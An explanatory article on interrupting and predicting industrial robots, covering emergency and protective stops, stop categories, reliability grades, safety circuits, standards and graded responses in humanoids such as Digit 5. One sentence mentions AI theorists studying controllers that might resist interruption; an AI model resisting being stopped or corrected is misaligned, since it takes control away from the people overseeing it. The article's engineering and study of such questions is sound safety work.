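# Keeping autonomous industrial robots predictable and interruptible

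## What it means to stop a robot and to predict one

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves parts, tools or goods in a factory or warehouse. Fences and locked gates have traditionally kept people away from these robots. Some now share floor space with workers, and some run on software that engineers train on data instead of writing line by line. Their designers want them to work without hesitation or supervision as conditions change, but also want a person to be able to stop or correct them at once.

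Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying half a tonne of gearbox housings down a warehouse aisle when a worker steps out from between two racks, a few metres ahead of it. A laser scanner at the front of the robot detects her legs. A colleague walking beside the robot presses the red emergency stop button on its side. Upstairs, a supervisor watching the fleet on a screen clicks "pause". The scanner, the button and the pause command can each stop the robot, but they differ in how reliable they have to be and in what has to happen before the robot moves again.

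### Arms, carts and robots that balance

The effect of a stop depends on the robot's physical form. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the classic industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes and stays in one place. Because its base doesn't move, the danger when it stops extends only as far as the arm can reach and anything it might throw can travel.

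The robot in the aisle is an industrial mobile robot, a newer type. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes these robots as machines that navigate on their own to set locations and carry neither driver nor passengers. They can run into people much as a vehicle can. Integrators (the firms that build robots into a working installation) can also mount an arm on top, which adds the arm's hazards to the vehicle's.

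A balancing robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its posture. Cutting its power may make it fall. John Keilman wrote in a mid-2026 article carried by Mint that some models weigh close to 200 pounds, or about 90 kg.

A robot's weight and strength are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. OSHA warns that robots able to lift only 3 kg are used in very dangerous applications; a light arm can hold a blade, for example. For a similar reason, ISO (2025), the international standards body, avoids the term "collaborative robot" in ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots. Only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can count as collaborative.

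### From stored commands to trained models

The Unimate, the first industrial robot, was unveiled in 1961, and General Motors used it on die castings. It followed step-by-step digital commands stored in memory. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, place this kind of control on the lowest of five levels. At the second level, sensors adjust the parameters of a fixed routine. The robot in the aisle probably belongs here, since it follows a planned route and corrects for obstacles. The third level covers systems built for one problem on one set of hardware. The fourth covers "foundational" systems, which developers train broadly and then tune for a particular job with little extra engineering. The fifth is a generalist system that could take on a new task from an instruction or a demonstration alone, as a human operator does.

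The interesting change happens at the fourth level, where many models take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output motor commands directly. Such control software, trained on data, is called a learned controller. Its attraction is flexibility. Kube and colleagues describe classical control as deterministic but inflexible, tied to a particular robot and task, which makes every change of product expensive.

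In their survey, Kube and colleagues also found that the models are far from ready for industrial use. They judged 324 models that can handle objects against 149 industrial criteria, including safety and real-time operation. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and each tended to do well in only one narrow area. A language model helped make the 48,276 judgements, under conservative rules and with a check against human experts, so any single model's score deserves less weight than the overall pattern.

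### What factories are running in 2026

Most of the world's industrial robots are still arms. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, reports that 5 million industrial robots were working in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the IFR forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. The IFR uses the ISO definition of an industrial robot, a manipulator programmable in three or more axes, so these totals exclude carts without arms.

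Carts appear in a different set of statistics. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, up 21% on the year before. That figure includes delivery robots as well as factory carts. It is best read as a minimum, because it comes from a sample of 238 suppliers and the federation does not scale it up to the whole industry.

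Humanoids are rare by comparison. According to the same release, about 7,000 full-size units were sold in 2025, and most current applications remain specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Fewer still are used in production. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted the robots to generate training data, and carmakers were piloting them in single or double digits per plant. The federation's definition does not require legs, so some of the 7,000 do not balance at all. Some humanoids already at work still have a barrier around them, such as the robots from the American maker Agility that Keilman describes working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory.

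None of these headline figures separates robots with learned controllers from the rest. They do show that the robots with the hardest stopping problems are a very small share of those in use, and that the rules and habits now in force developed around arms running fixed programs.

### Three stops in one aisle

The scanner in the aisle triggers a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a scanner or gate switch starts automatically. The colleague's red button triggers an emergency stop, which a person starts by hand to end a danger and which takes priority over every other function. The supervisor's click is an ordinary pause, which ISO 10218-1 calls a normal stop. The standard has a separate clause for each of the three, but other documents use different names. A table in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the standard, lists the clause on protective stops opposite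 the heading "operational stop" from the EU machinery rules.

Protective stops and emergency stops differ most clearly in how the robot restarts. According to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, a worker can end a protective stop on the Korean company's arms by pushing the arm, provided that its tool is inside a designated zone and someone has enabled the feature. The default emergency stop on the same arms brakes the robot and then cuts its power, so someone has to deliberately restart it.

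A pause does not protect workers from a restart, because a robot that is standing still may only be waiting for a signal to resume. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

Employers and manufacturers treat the first two stops as complementary. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, an employer's rulebook, requires every robot system to have both and the emergency stop to be independent. The manual excerpted in ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions* forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards.

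How the machine brakes is a separate matter from who or what made it brake. Engineers sort braking into three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* takes from the electrical standard IEC 60204-1:

- Category 0 cuts power at once. Each joint of an arm then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A fire calls for this kind of stop in Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.
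- Category 1 brakes under power and cuts the power at standstill. An arm keeps to its path on the way down. Control Design's example is a machine that holds sheet material under tension, where a sudden loss of power could break the sheet.
- Category 2 brakes and leaves the power on, ready for the next movement. An operator who is nudging a machine forward in small steps wants this one. Control Design notes that it may not serve as an emergency stop.

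When the cart is carrying its half-tonne load, a category 1 stop can spread the braking over a metre or so and keep the housings on the deck. A category 0 stop doesn't control the braking, so the housings may slide off.

### How reliable a stop has to be

A stop that fails when needed is worse than no stop, because people were relying on it. Engineers therefore identify the functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. These are called safety functions, and each must meet a set reliability. The scanner's stop is a safety function, but the cart's route planner normally isn't, because if it fails while the scanner still works, the housings arrive late and nobody is hurt.

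The performance level (PL) grades that reliability from a to e, with e the strictest, and depends largely on how many dangerous failures per hour engineers expect. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions lists the default levels in ISO 10218-2:2025, the companion standard for complete robot installations. A protective stop and the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm per second both need PL d, while an emergency stop needs only PL c.

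The red stop button probably gets a lower grade than the scanner because it is a backup for whatever the scanner misses. The scanner has to work every time somebody walks into the aisle, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

Safety functions usually run on a safety controller, a dedicated and certified computer separate from the robot's main control. In the aisle, the scanner sends its signal to this computer, which stops the wheels regardless of what the navigation software commands.

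All of this is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, in which it endangers no one. For an arm above a workbench, that normally means standing still with the brakes on. If the arm has pinned somebody against a post, however, it has to be moved to free them, which is one use for the clause in ISO 10218-1 on moving a robot without drive power. The cart is in a safe state when it is standing still with its load secure, preferably without blocking a fire exit. The safe state for balancing robots is not yet settled. Keilman reports that an ISO expert panel is studying the loss of stability and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

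### Two meanings of "predictable"

OSHA's manual states that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, but it also lists ways they can still surprise people. A program may contain a movement that rarely occurs, or call another program that runs at a different speed. If a conveyor breaks down, the robot may react unexpectedly even though it is working as designed and validated. These movements are all in the code, so in one sense they are predictable, but a person standing next to the robot would not expect them.

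"Predictable" covers two different properties. Bounded behaviour is guaranteed to stay within stated limits, even if nobody can foresee its details. Engineers can verify this. ISO 10218-1 has clauses on limiting a robot's speed, the space it moves in, its stopping time and its stopping distance, and an annex on how to measure the last two. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. Measuring the robot alone cannot establish this, because it also depends on the observer's expectations.

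A robot can have either property without the other. For example, an arm with a learned controller might sort returned goods into bins while a safety controller holds it below 250 mm per second and inside a marked volume. Those limits bound the arm's motion, and an engineer can test them and sign off on them. But the worker across the table still can't predict which item the arm will reach for next, or tell why it has just drawn back from the last one.

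Now suppose a cart has taken the same route at the same walking pace every morning for two years. Everybody knows where it is going and steps aside for it. But no safety function caps its speed, so one faulty wheel sensor could send it down the aisle at full power, towards people who no longer watch it. The second case is arguably more dangerous, because the cart's good record has made people less cautious. OSHA calls over-familiarity the most common problem among the human errors it discusses. People who know a robot well put themselves in danger while they program or repair it.

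Calibrated trust means relying on a robot as much as its reliability warrants. A worker with calibrated trust will turn her back on the slow, bounded arm but watch the cart.

Keilman makes a different distinction, between "deterministic" robots that follow fixed rules and "probabilistic" ones that run on AI. The distinction is real, but it doesn't match either meaning of "predictable". A robot running a deterministic program can startle the people around it, as OSHA's examples show, and a separate safety controller can put firm limits on a probabilistic robot.

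### Why more of one means less of the other

If the warehouse widens the cart's scanner field from one metre to three, the cart will also halt for people who were never going to cross its path. Each of these nuisance stops, triggered when no one is in danger, delays the housings. If the stop cuts power, somebody also has to walk over and restart the machine. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that a category 0 stop, the hardest kind, can wear the joint brakes and shorten the robot's life, and advises against using one unless it is unavoidable. Delays can also create hazards, since OSHA lists pressure to resume production among the sources of robot accidents.

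Extra stops can also make the robot harder to predict. A cart that brakes sharply for no visible reason surprises anyone walking behind it. An arm in a category 0 stop may swing off its usual path just when people nearby most need to know where it is going.

If the cart steers around people instead of stopping for them, it gets more work done, but a worker in the aisle has to guess whether it will pass on her left or her right. Guessing is harder if a learned controller chooses the manoeuvre from camera images, because the controller may respond differently to two situations that look the same to her. OSHA notes more generally that AI lets robots change what they do in response to their sensors, which helps production but can introduce new hazards.

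Chipmakers hope to avoid this trade-off. Amit Goel of Nvidia told Keilman that the company's new safety system for humanoids stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it keep working when they are safe. The system's judgement of what is unsafe then has to be at least as dependable as the stop it controls. A simpler option is to give up some capability. Brad Porter, the founder of the robot maker Cobot, told Keilman that his firm's wheeled machines move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. These limits make them easier to stop and easier to follow, but rule out jobs that need speed or strength.

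Engineers and researchers have defended five answers to this problem. Some would keep the stop simple and separate from the robot's autonomy. Others want a response fitted to the situation, which might mean slowing down, moving away or finishing a step before halting. A third group would limit what the robot can do, so that people seldom need to intervene. Designers who study how people and robots work together focus on machines that workers can understand and correct. Some AI theorists ask how to build a controller that has no reason to resist interruption. These groups disagree on four questions that evidence can help answer: whether stopping at once is the safest response, whether a stop can come in time, whether workplaces keep and use the safeguards they are given, and whether anyone can responsibly give a learned system a safety function.

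## The case for a simple stop kept separate from the autonomy

The most established of the five answers comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards caused by failures in a machine's control system. Engineers in this field want the part that stops a robot to be simple enough that they can check every way it might fail. The stop must not depend on the part of the robot that may be wrong, and once it has acted, no other command may overrule it.

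The rest of the robot can then be as complicated as its makers like. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) separates the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions from everything else, which is usually much larger. In the warehouse cart, everything else includes the map, the route planner, the fleet software and any learned model that interprets camera images. An engineer has to show only that a scanner, a button, a safety controller and a few relays can cut the power, not that all the other parts work.

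Suppose the cart's navigation software fails to recognise a person once in 10,000 encounters, and the scanner's stop fails once in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in a billion encounters. In practice they are never fully independent. A forklift can knock both the scanner and the camera out of line, and a voltage spike can burn out two relays at once. Hauke and colleagues therefore score each design on its measures against shared causes, for example giving 15 points for physically separating two channels and 20 for building them differently, and treat a score of 65 as adequate.

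### From the button to the brakes

One of the circuits Hauke and colleagues work through is much like the one behind the cart's red button. It has emergency stop buttons, a safety module (a small, single-purpose safety controller) and two relays that feed the motor.

Each stop button holds two contacts. Current flows through both until somebody presses the button, which mechanically forces both open. If one contact sticks, the other still breaks its circuit. A cut wire has the same effect as a press, so it stops the machine needlessly but leaves nobody unprotected.

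The safety module stops the machine as soon as either current disappears. It also compares the two, because if only one has disappeared, a contact or a wire must be faulty. A module of this kind normally blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. It also tests its own electronics.

This circuit performs a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the safety controller typically cuts the power after a fixed time, even if the drive fails to brake. If braking does fail, the machine travels further than it should, but the motor stops driving it once the power is cut.

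Mechanical brakes can fail too, usually by wearing out. Hauke and colleagues describe a compressed-air cylinder with both a shut-off valve and a brake on its rod. Either can stop the movement alone, and a sensor measures how far the rod overruns, so a worn brake shows up as a longer overrun. They recommend replacing that brake about every five years. The sensor maker Leuze warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop under gravity even after the air supply has been safely shut off.

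The module removes the motor's torque by switching off both relays. If the contacts of one relay weld shut, which is the typical fault, the other still cuts the supply. Each relay also has an extra contact, rigidly linked to the main ones, that lets the module detect the weld before the next start. Another of the circuits uses a circuit breaker as the second switch. If the main switch fails to open, a monitoring device trips the breaker upstream.

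After that the machine has to stay stopped. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, requires the stop to hold until someone resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect before then. The cart's navigation software can keep sending drive commands, but the wheels don't turn. A person resets the stop by releasing the latched button. Releasing it must not start the machine, so restarting takes a separate command.

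The separate command matters most when several people are at work. Two technicians may be inside the danger zone when a colleague outside, who can't see them, releases the button. The switch maker IDEC notes that the standards require an intentional reset but specify nothing to prevent an unintended one. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start-up. Anyone working inside the machine should lock out its power supply instead.

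OSHA describes a category 2 protective stop in which the arm stands still under power while the safety system monitors for movement. The arm may resume automatically once the system detects that nobody is in the area.

Hauke and colleagues calculate 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the whole emergency stop circuit, or about one in 1,300 years of continuous service. A company with 1,300 such circuits should therefore expect roughly one dangerous failure a year, although the failure would hurt somebody only if they needed the stop before anyone found the fault. The button and the pair of relays each account for almost half of the risk.

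The figure is based on somebody pressing every button at least once a year. Faults can build up unnoticed between presses, and more than two of them may disable the stop. A button that nobody has pressed for five years is therefore less reliable than calculated.

### Why robots usually need PL d

The result puts the circuit in PL e, which covers rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The example required only PL d, which allows up to ten times as many.

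Engineers determine the required level from how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. A blow from an industrial robot can usually cause lasting injury or death. For injuries that severe, the standard method gives PL d if people are often within reach (more than once every 15 minutes) but have time to step back, or if they are seldom within reach but could not escape.

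The paper-cutting guillotine in Hauke and colleagues' example requires PL e because its operator reaches under the blade in every cycle and has virtually no chance of pulling back in time. A studio hoist that only skilled staff operate, under supervision, requires PL c.

Most robots fall between the guillotine and the hoist. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made PL d a blanket rule and also required an architecture called category 3, in which no single fault disables the safety function. (These architecture categories are unrelated to stop categories.) IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 edition largely replaces the blanket rule with a default for each function, such as PL c for the emergency stop. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b. A designer may depart from a default but must carry out and document a fuller risk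 assessment.

In practice, the emergency stop often exceeds PL c because it shares circuits with functions that have stricter requirements. On the guillotine, for example, it uses stopping functions that already meet PL e.

A change to the category 3 requirement, which engineers at the controls manufacturer KEBA discussed before the standard was published, could matter more. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) reports that the draft no longer required category 3 if the failure rate was low enough, with one option set at 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Markus Winter, a product manager at KEBA, asked whether single-channel safety systems would follow. These would be simpler still, but they would lose the second channel, which covers for a failed component however unlikely the failure was. A failure rate is an estimate, and a single-channel design has no backup if that estimate is wrong.

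### Devices that stop the robot when a signal ends

An emergency stop button does nothing until somebody presses it, whereas enabling switches and wireless stops let the robot move only while a signal continues.

The enabling switch protects people who program a robot from close up. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, from the US automation association A3, explains that the programmer stands inside the safeguarded space while the robot can move, and that the handheld control unit is the primary safeguard. The unit's switch has three positions, and the robot can move only when the switch is in the middle one.

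Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* explains that a light spring returns the switch to "off" when the programmer lets go, and that squeezing past a much stronger spring below the middle position also turns it off. A frightened person may drop the unit or clench it, and an ordinary hold-down switch would keep the robot running if clenched.

According to a manual from the robot maker ABB, the switch permits movement but doesn't start it. The programmer still has to give a motion command, and the robot normally stays at or below 250 mm per second. For tests at full operating speed, the German accident insurers' guide *Industrial robots* (DGUV) also requires a motion control that the person must keep pressed and a protected position with at least half a metre between the robot and the fence.

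Even so, an arm in certain poses, called singularities, may make an unexpected motion that the handheld unit did not command. A3 describes a requirement that the robot stop before such a motion, warn the programmer and wait for a specific response.

Because a wireless link is unreliable, the transmitter for a wireless stop sends a regular signal that all is well, and the robot stops when the signal fails to arrive. A flat battery, a broken transmitter or an operator walking out of range therefore also stops the robot. If the transmitter sent a message only when somebody pressed the button, a lost message would leave the robot running.

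The receiver must also reject signals that arrive but can't be trusted. For a digger whose hand control sends commands over a data cable, Hauke and colleagues list seven transmission errors that the safety protocol has to detect: repetition, loss, insertion, wrong order, corruption, delay and masquerade, in which a message appears to come from a different sender. A radio link can have the same errors, and it loses messages far more easily.

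This is why radio dropouts cause nuisance stops. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 messages a second and a cart stops after missing four in a row, which takes a fifth of a second. If each message is lost at random with probability *p*, the chance of losing four in a row is *p*⁴. With 1% of messages lost, the cart stops needlessly about once every 1,400 hours. With 10% lost, perhaps because a rack full of steel parts is blocking the signal, it stops about every nine minutes.

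Waiting for eight missed messages would restore the interval to about two months of continuous running. But if the link has actually failed when somebody presses the button, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel another 30 cm before it began to brake. These numbers are illustrative, and real message losses tend to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more common.

Manufacturers know about the problem. FORT Robotics (2026) advertises a wearable stop with a range of 200 metres, designed for buildings crowded with radio signals and with "minimal risk of signal drops", but gives no dropout rate. The product is certified to safety integrity level 3 (roughly PL e), but such levels count only dangerous failures, so a wireless stop could still qualify if lost signals halted every cart in the building each morning.

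Wired stop circuits can also stop a machine for no reason. In a two-channel circuit, either channel can stop the machine, so twice as many parts can cause a false stop. Functional safety engineers deliberately accept the extra false stops. Workers may not, since a machine that keeps stopping gives them a reason to bypass its safeguards.

### What the standards require

ISO 13850 applies to almost all machines, apart from hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must respond to a single human action, work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not interfere with other protective measures, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person.

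IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical side, including the stop categories and the ban on using category 2 for an emergency stop. According to Hauke and colleagues, it also requires control circuits to keep an appropriate level of safety when something fails, and the machine's risk assessment sets that level.

ISO 10218 is specific to robots and takes precedence over ISO 13850 where the two differ. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions of the robot itself, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. One addition is a safety function for the normal stop, the kind a worker uses at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions says it is meant to let the robot stop without dropping its load and to give people less reason to misuse the emergency stop for everyday halts. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed the new edition as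 a harmonised standard, so authorities there now presume that a robot built to it meets the safety requirements of EU machinery law that the standard covers.

The US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of ISO 10218. ANSI notes that it uses the new term "monitored standstill" for the powered stop that OSHA describes, and that a third part covers the companies using the robots. The rules are no longer simple, even if the circuits are, and the ISO part on complete installations grew from 72 pages to 223.

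Carts come under a separate US series, R15.08, with one part each for manufacturers, integrators and users. ANSI reports that the part for manufacturers was reaffirmed in 2026 with no technical changes since 2020. That part is intended mainly for workplaces where the people around the robots have been trained, and a lorry driver visiting the warehouse may not have been.

### Why the red button is only a backup

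ISO 13850 forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. ISO (1996) already described it as a backup, for instance in case something else fails. The reason is that a person has to trigger it, which is also why Leuze ranks it below technical safeguards. That person must notice the danger, decide to act, find the button and reach it, and may run out of time. The worker who steps into the aisle may not have seen the cart, but the scanner works without her help.

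The emergency stop is a backup, but it still has to be dependable. Hauke and colleagues point out that people need it most when a guard has failed or been defeated. Control Design reports that a 1999 US robot standard required separate circuits for safety stops and emergency stops because the two have different functions.

The button also has to be within reach. Factories sometimes fit a collar around it to prevent accidental presses, but European Commission guidance rejects full collars in principle because they can obstruct a hand. The rules accept some accidental stops in exchange for easier access.

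People also need to know what a button stops. Each one has a "span of control", which iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* describes as a section of a machine, a whole machine or a group. The button on one cart may not stop the cart behind it. A disconnected portable control still has a red button, so a worker could mistake it for a working one. The 1996 edition of ISO 13850 warned designers to avoid this confusion.

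### The objection that a simple stop ignores context

A simple stop takes no account of the situation. It may halt a cart in front of a fire door, or freeze an arm holding a hot casting above somebody's workbench. Critics argue that a robot with cameras and a model of its surroundings could choose a better action.

Functional-safety engineers reply that the autonomy may have misjudged the context. A worker's colleague needs to press the button on a moving cart only when the navigation software has misjudged the scene, perhaps by classifying the worker's legs as part of a rack. At that point, the software is usually doing what it has calculated to be right.

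Suppose the warehouse tries to reduce nuisance stops by letting the scanner brake the cart only when the navigation software confirms that the object ahead is a person. The scanner then can't stop the cart for anyone the software misses. With the failure rates assumed earlier, the software misses one person in 10,000, so the combined failure rate rises from one in a billion to at least one in 10,000.

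The engineers can also say that they consider context when they design the stop. ISO 13850 requires a machine to stop appropriately and without creating additional hazards. They can choose how hard the machine brakes, which stop category it uses and in what order its parts shut down. They can keep a magnetic gripper switched on so that it doesn't drop the casting, or make the machine reverse a little to free a trapped hand. They have weeks to think about these choices and can test the result.

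A worker may have perhaps a second to press the emergency stop. ISO 13850 therefore requires a design that lets workers decide to press it without considering the effects. If they had to wonder whether stopping might make things worse, some would hesitate and others would not press it at all.

This answer is convincing for machines whose safe response is always the same. An arm bolted to the floor, with good brakes and a gripper that holds on without power, is close to being such a machine. The answer is weaker for a robot whose safe response depends on where it is and what it is doing. It is weakest for a balancing robot, which may fall on someone if it loses power, so engineers may not be able to choose one response in advance.

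## The case for a response fitted to the situation

The third generation of Digit, a two-legged humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, had only one safety function, a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but if the link between the two failed, Digit fell over. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, this created risks the company had not accounted for. Later versions carry the controller on board and brake before the power goes off, but every Digit at a customer's site still works behind a barrier.

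Several makers of humanoids and safety systems argue that a robot whose only safety response is a hard stop will be either unsafe, because the stop itself can hurt someone (for instance, if the robot falls), or useless, because it halts whenever somebody walks by or can work only inside a cage. These companies want a graded response, in which the robot slows down, moves away, sits down, finishes a step or stops, depending on the situation.

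Frequent stops waste a lot of working time. Suppose people walk close to a humanoid 20 times an hour. If each approach causes a stop that takes two minutes to reset, the robot stands idle for 40 minutes of that hour. If it instead slows to half speed for ten seconds each time, it loses less than two minutes of work.

Cages take up floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. Assuming he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

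### Slowing down before stopping

The simplest graded response has two steps. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a fixed arm with a yellow warning zone around a red hazard zone. When a person enters the yellow zone, the arm slows but keeps working. If the person then enters the red zone, the arm stops.

On a vehicle, the zones move with the machine, and the right distance depends on the job. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a "Safety Monitor" for unmanned ground vehicles, with rules that vary with the mission and how near people are. If the vehicle breaks a rule, the monitor slows or stops it. The monitor is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems, so engineers can test it separately.

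Much of the functional-safety argument still applies to this design, since a separate part still makes the final decision. But that part now selects from more than one response, and it needs more information to select well.

### Digit 5

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) applies the idea to a robot that has to keep its balance. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall, weighs 129 kg and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, according to the Australian technology site techAU. Agility wants it to be "cooperatively safe", by which the company means that it can share a space with people, at a safe distance, without barriers.

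Digit 5's cameras and other vision-based sensors feed an onboard Nvidia computer, the IGX Thor, which looks for people in real time. Depending on what the computer finds, the robot avoids the person, stops or sits down. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Digit 5 can move out of the way of someone walking towards it and stand still for someone who is passing. In Agility's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

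Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the robot's response depends on what kind of human presence it detects. In the remark, which Tangermann quotes, he doesn't specify the distances or speeds at which the response changes.

Sitting probably makes the most sense when somebody suddenly appears close by. A seated humanoid can't fall as far as a standing one, and its legs may no longer need power. This would fit an earlier description by Agility's chief executive, who said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that a humanoid coming down an aisle must first recognise that the thing ahead is a human and not a stone pillar, and then power off parts of itself.

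A separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone gets too close, but it is not fully independent of the rest of the robot. It can respond only to people whom the sensors and the AI have detected, and whether anyone can certify such detection is a separate question. It also relies on the rest of the robot to carry out the response. Two relays can cut the power to a motor whatever the software is doing, but to sit down, the robot needs working legs, a charged battery and a controller that can keep its 129 kg balanced on the way down.

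The load complicates matters further. Tech Briefs reports that Melonee Wise, then an Agility executive, included safety responses and payload control among seven challenges that humanoids must meet before they can leave their cages. She also explained why makers can't simply copy the rule for carts, which stay safe by keeping their distance and stopping when a person gets too close. A humanoid also has to balance and handle objects. If Digit 5 is holding a full bin when somebody comes round the corner, it has to sit down without dropping the bin on that person's feet.

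Digit 5 also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. Agility has kept the hard stop as well. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that the company has teamed up with FORT Robotics, which makes wireless stops, on a pendant that lets a manager halt a robot immediately.

### What Agility has shown so far

The evidence that Digit 5 can do all this comes almost entirely from Agility. Before the company introduced the robot, its chief executive told McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem but that "we have solved it". According to techAU, a few customers should get early access in the first half of 2027, with general availability by the end of that year. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark it needs for sale in the European Union.

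The company's earlier models have operated for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal, and Agility Robotics reports that an officially recognised US test laboratory approved Digit on a customer's production line. Those hours may show that the legs and grippers are dependable, but barriers kept people away, so there is little evidence of how the robot behaves when someone walks up to it.

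Agility also has strong commercial reasons to be optimistic. Claims Journal reports that the company had about $1.8 million in revenue and a $140 million operating loss in 2025, is going public this year, and has about $300 million in multiyear orders. The article also says that legged humanoids are less predictable, and a bigger safety risk near people, than similar wheeled machines.

### FORT's case for layers

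FORT sells safety systems for mobile robots, so it too would gain if customers wanted more than a stop button. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, its chief technology officer, Nathan Bivans, argues that most safety systems have too little information about the robot's state, surroundings and goals. They therefore have to respond as if the worst case were happening, though it rarely is, and they restrict the robot when it is doing nothing dangerous.

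Bivans thinks the safety system is too simple, though he doesn't object to keeping it separate from navigation, which he calls common practice. He wants a middle layer between the autonomy and the hard stop that can distinguish a minor course correction from a life-saving intervention. He calls this "layered criticality".

The proposal includes a safety zone that the robot recalculates as it moves, based on its speed, the friction of the floor and the height of its centre of gravity. If grip is the only limit, a wheeled robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs about 20 cm to brake on dry concrete with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and nearly 60 cm on an oily patch with a coefficient of 0.2. A fixed zone has to be large enough for an oily floor everywhere, whereas a calculated one can shrink on dry floor and let the robot pass closer to people. But if the robot mistakes an oily floor for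 a dry one, its zone will be about 40 cm too short.

Another part is a site-wide controller. A robot would request permission from it before entering an area, and the decision would depend on how many people are there and how critical the task is. If the area filled up, the controller would lower the robot's speed, and nobody would have to reset anything afterwards. Robots would also warn neighbouring machines and workers' wearable devices milliseconds before losing their balance.

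All of this depends on wireless links, which bring back the choice between nuisance stops and slow reactions. Millisecond speed also helps a neighbouring machine more than a person, who can't move away that fast. Bivans sits on the US expert body that advises ISO on robot safety, so he knows the existing standards well, but he offers no test results for the alternative.

### What Nvidia's Halos does on the floor

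Nvidia has turned a similar idea into a product. In June 2026, it announced Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware and software, and Agility is the first company to adopt it. The IGX Thor computer contains what Nvidia calls a safety island, a small processor with its own power, clock and connections. It is physically isolated from the main processor that runs the AI.

The more distinctive part is "outside-in" safety, which supplements the robot's own sensors with cameras mounted around the building. Software analyzes the images and slows or stops a robot when something enters a protected area. When the area is clear, the robot may go faster. In the warehouse aisle, a scanner on the cart can't detect a worker who is still between two racks, but a ceiling camera might detect her several seconds before she steps out.

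NVIDIA describes this use among others, with virtual tripwires at blind corners and high racks. In another example, cameras monitor the inside of a lorry trailer while a driverless forklift loads it at full speed until a person enters. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland has successfully inspected the forklift example as a safety concept, but that is different from a record of loading trailers without injury.

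Cameras fail in ways that scanners don't. *フィジカルAIの次の焦点は「安全」へ* (中村, 2026), a Japanese news article on the launch, explains that Halos also returns robots to a safe operating state when a change in lighting or a blocked camera makes the images less reliable. This only covers failures the system can notice, so it doesn't help when the software fails to recognise a crouching worker in a clear, well-lit image.

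Nvidia's answer is redundancy. According to Business Report, if one system misreads a situation, another can intervene or override it. How much this helps depends on what the override can do. If the ceiling camera can only slow the cart down, a false alarm delays it by a few seconds, and if the camera misses a person, the cart's own scanner still works as before. If the camera can also speed the cart up and it misses a person, the scanner has to stop a faster cart, possibly in too little space. Halos is meant to both slow carts down and speed them up, and much of its commercial appeal lies in the higher speeds.

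### When permission ends halfway through a task

Bivans's site controller grants permission, so it must also be able to withdraw it, perhaps while a robot is moving. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that this case needs its own plan because physical actions are not "atomic", a computing term for operations that happen either completely or not at all. A database can cancel a half-finished payment as if it had never begun, but a robot interrupted while carrying a casting still has to put it down somewhere.

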